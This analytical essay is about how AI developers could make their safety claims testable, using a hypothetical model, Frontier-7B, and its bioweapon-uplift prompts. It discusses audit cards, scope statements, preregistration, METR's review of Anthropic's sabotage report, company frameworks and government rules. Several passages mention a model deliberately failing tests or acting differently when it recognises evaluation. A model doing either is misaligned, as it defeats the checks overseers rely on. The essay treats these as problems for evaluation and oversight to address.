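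Frontier-7B's makers would have to write that their 2,400 prompts cover the main routes to a weapon, that answering prompts resembles helping a real attacker, and that asking one question at a time shows the model's full ability. The original claim gave critics little to test, but a biologist could challenge these statements by naming a route that the prompts miss, and a tester with better software could do so by showing that the model can do more.

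One proposal would require a developer to halt development if it could not justify its assumptions. Because admitting that an assumption is shaky would force a developer to stop, the rule gives developers a reason to bluff, and it depends on outside reviewers who can recognise when they do. No regulator appears to have adopted it.

Barnett and Thiergart argue in their later paper that tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because a developer can't be sure that its testers got the best performance from the model. They see a possible way around this for misuse. Testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous answers, and they can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or one they have trained for the task. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights. The developer could therefore add that its claim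 lapses if the weights leak, which is a definite event.

They see no similar solution for a model that might act against its developers, because it could fail a test on purpose or use abilities that no tester had found. Claims about future models are also weak, since developers usually assume that some milder, measurable ability will appear well before the dangerous one. A company could at least make that assumption checkable by recording which ability it expects to see first.

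Audit cards, proposed by Staufer and colleagues, cover more of the background. An auditor would report who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work, as well as justifications, assumptions and limitations. The auditor would also state when the findings become obsolete, for example after substantial retraining. For Frontier-7B, readers would learn whether the testers worked for the company and how much time they had. Auditors would also interpret the scores, but the card's main features do not include a failing score fixed in advance.

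Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, eight did not state their assumptions at all and none stated them fully. Most of the 21 governance frameworks they examined gave little guidance on reporting.

A company can fill in any of these forms with boilerplate, such as "we assume that our testing was adequate". *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that completing a documentation checklist does not connect the evidence to the decision based on it. One way to spot boilerplate is to ask whether the same sentence could appear in a report on any other model, as "our prompts cover the main routes to a weapon" could. Naming the nine routes the prompts cover and the two they leave out would make that sentence specific to one report.

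### Narrowing the claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors list every safety claim in a paper and attach a scope statement to each. In their example, a company tested a launch candidate with its refusals relaxed and its safeguards off. It gave the model no tools, did not estimate how often the judges made mistakes, and did not check whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

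These admissions matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "medium uplift" means giving useful answers to more than 2% of such prompts, and that the judges find 30 useful answers among the 2,400.

| Condition | Share of prompts with useful answers | 95% confidence interval | Below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges catch every useful answer | 1.25% | 0.9% to 1.8% | Yes |
| The judges miss one useful answer in three | 1.9% | 1.3% to 2.7% | Unclear |
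| Better tools would double the rate | 2.5% | 1.8% to 3.6% | Unclear |
| The judges miss one in three and better tools would double the rate | 3.75% | 2.6% to 5.3% | No |

The scope statement lets readers see more than the top row. They learn that the company has not excluded the other three, and they can ask for the judges' error rate or for a second test with tools.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the public evaluation results it covers lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Its tool collects results automatically, because forms that evaluators must fill in by hand have rarely caught on. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Most of the results come from ordinary benchmarks, so the figures are weak evidence about tests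 for weapons in particular.

Publishing all 2,400 prompts might help someone build a weapon. Under a proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues, such material could be kept from the public but would still go to a confidential panel of five to seven academics and staff of national AI safety institutes. The panel would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate, and the public would also get a summary of the methods and results and a reason for the secrecy.

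Their checklist also asks for a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty with every numerical safety claim. Numbers make mistakes easier to find, including one in their own example, where safety training "reduces" the rate at which the model refuses dangerous requests from 71% to 94%, which is an increase.

NeurIPS has not adopted the proposal. The first stage would only add questions to the form that authors already fill in, and the panel would begin with at most five papers a cycle. The bigger limitation is that the proposal covers conference papers, while companies publish system cards and risk reports on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but a company with a weak rule-out claim would have good reason to publish it elsewhere.

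### Registering the result in advance

None of these rules stops Frontier-7B's developers from choosing the 2% limit after seeing a score of 1.25%. To prevent that, they could deposit a dated document with an outside body before the test, stating the model version, prompts, limit and expected result. They could also promise to treat the limit as crossed if the top of the confidence interval is above 2%. With 2,400 prompts, that would happen at 35 useful answers, which would give the claim a failing score that anyone could understand.

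Reporting the expected result is useful too. If staff predict 10 to 40 useful answers and the judges find 150, the model has failed the test and the staff have shown they did not understand the model well. An outside body could score such predictions over many tests and build a track record.

Medical researchers have tried registration for decades. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded American heart trials in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Researchers began to register trials publicly in 2000. Of the 30 trials before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 afterwards. Other things changed in those years, but the drop is about what one would expect if researchers had previously picked their main outcome after seeing the data.

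Someone also has to compare the published report with the registered plan. In *COMPare*, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

For AI risk reports, registration seems to be only a proposal so far. STREAM's checklist has an item on it, and the framework by Reuel and colleagues includes it, though separate registration systems would hold the records.

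A company could also register a test that it knows its model will pass. Suppose a safe model would pass 99% of the time and a dangerous one 90% of the time. A pass then favours safety by only 1.1 to 1. The company could measure this weakness by training a copy of Frontier-7B to help with weapons, under tight security, and giving it the same test. If the copy also stays below 2%, the test cannot rule out that a model is dangerous. As another safeguard, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors choose the measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's choices.

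### Letting an outsider read the private version

External review can hold a company to its claims even when the public can't see the evidence. A company has less to gain from publishing a misleading report if it knows an outsider will read the private version and publish any disagreement.

METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on roughly these terms. METR received the unredacted report and other material. In its published review, it summarised Anthropic's argument and the redactions, assessed whether the evidence was sufficient and how strong the reasoning was, and explained where it disagreed and what Anthropic should do to reduce the risk.

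Anthropic later sent METR a revised report, dated 3 March 2026. METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to rely on its review of the original. This is a good practice, because a company that fixes its mistakes before publication could otherwise appear never to have made them.

METR disagreed mainly about the tests of the model's alignment, which it thought could have missed problems because the model may recognise when it is being tested. It still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. METR tested Anthropic's reasoning in its review but did not make the conclusion easier to check, since its summary gives no number for the phrase either. A reviewer could make such a conclusion easier to check by publishing its own probability, even if the company declined to give one.

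The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy is more detailed. Anthropic commits to acknowledging each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. In a full review, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not reveal confidential details but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

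Reviewers also assess whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any hidden passage is important to their disagreements with the report. Readers can then learn that something significant is missing without learning what it is. If Anthropic redacted the judges' error rate for a claim like the one about Frontier-7B, the reviewer could say that the conclusion depends on a hidden figure that is worse than readers would expect.

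The policy requires such a review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, calls the first condition "a very high bar". A model meets this condition if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, but it based the declaration on future models, so it could argue that its next report needs no review.

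According to Anthropic's summary of its policy changes, the April 2026 version let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, approve reviewers and request a review. The July policy requires Anthropic to carry out a review of all or part of a report if the Trust asks. But the review can be private, so the trustees might learn of a serious disagreement that the public never hears about.

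Anthropic calls external review an experiment and says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. It also plans a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own policy, but this doesn't cover whether its judgments were right. American intelligence agencies also check procedure but not accuracy.

Any review also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. A favourable finding on Frontier-7B might lapse if the company retrained the model, gave it new tools or lost control of its weights. Readers would then know that the finding no longer applied without waiting for an accident.

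### What companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table gives some of the more measurable commitments.

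| Company | Measurable part | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for "several months" | How many months |
| OpenAI | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The highest acceptable probability |
| xAI | Misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | The highest acceptable probability |
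| Google DeepMind | Security levels from an outside standard, matched to danger thresholds | Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse |

Companies were most exact about the size of a harm and the procedures they would follow. None said what probability of severe harm it would accept, and none set a numerical target for its safeguards, such as allowing no more than 1% of attempts to trick a model to succeed. Most thresholds used phrases like "meaningful uplift" with no definition of "meaningful". No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, though Anthropic's newer terms for reviewers partly address this.

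The study graded what companies wrote, so a company could score well and still break its promises. The grades also involve judgment, and all the graders worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the policy of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they graded. Even so, anyone can check the documents to confirm that the probabilities are missing.

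Rankings like this can penalize companies for being open. Six companies, including Mistral AI, had promised safety policies at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published one, so they received no grade, while Cohere got 8% for publishing a weak one. A company can also escape criticism by deleting a commitment. xAI's draft policy contained specific thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. Graders could reduce these problems by giving zero to companies that break a promise to publish and by recording every deleted threshold, but only governments can make all companies publish.

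### What governments ask for

The European Union comes closest to requiring checkable claims. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

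Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and define measurable levels of danger. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next level and describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A company that took the last two duties seriously would produce forecasts that someone could later check.

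But the Code accepts estimates in words. One of its examples pairs a probability of "unlikely" with a "high" impact, so a company could comply with a phrase much like "very low". The full reports also go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. The AI Office could still check the forecasts and publish each company's accuracy.

The American rules are looser. California penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk but does not require a probability. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

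The Accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed that by 31 December it will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments includes a risk estimate, a failing score or a published audit.

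It is also unclear who will check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole, though Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

None of these rules requires a company to publish a numerical probability of catastrophe. The companies could still make their rule-out claims testable by using the January standards to require that the score that would count as failing be filed with the auditor before each test. For Frontier-7B, the auditor would not need to judge how likely a catastrophe is, only to confirm that the company had set the limit at 35 useful answers in advance and that the judges had found 30.
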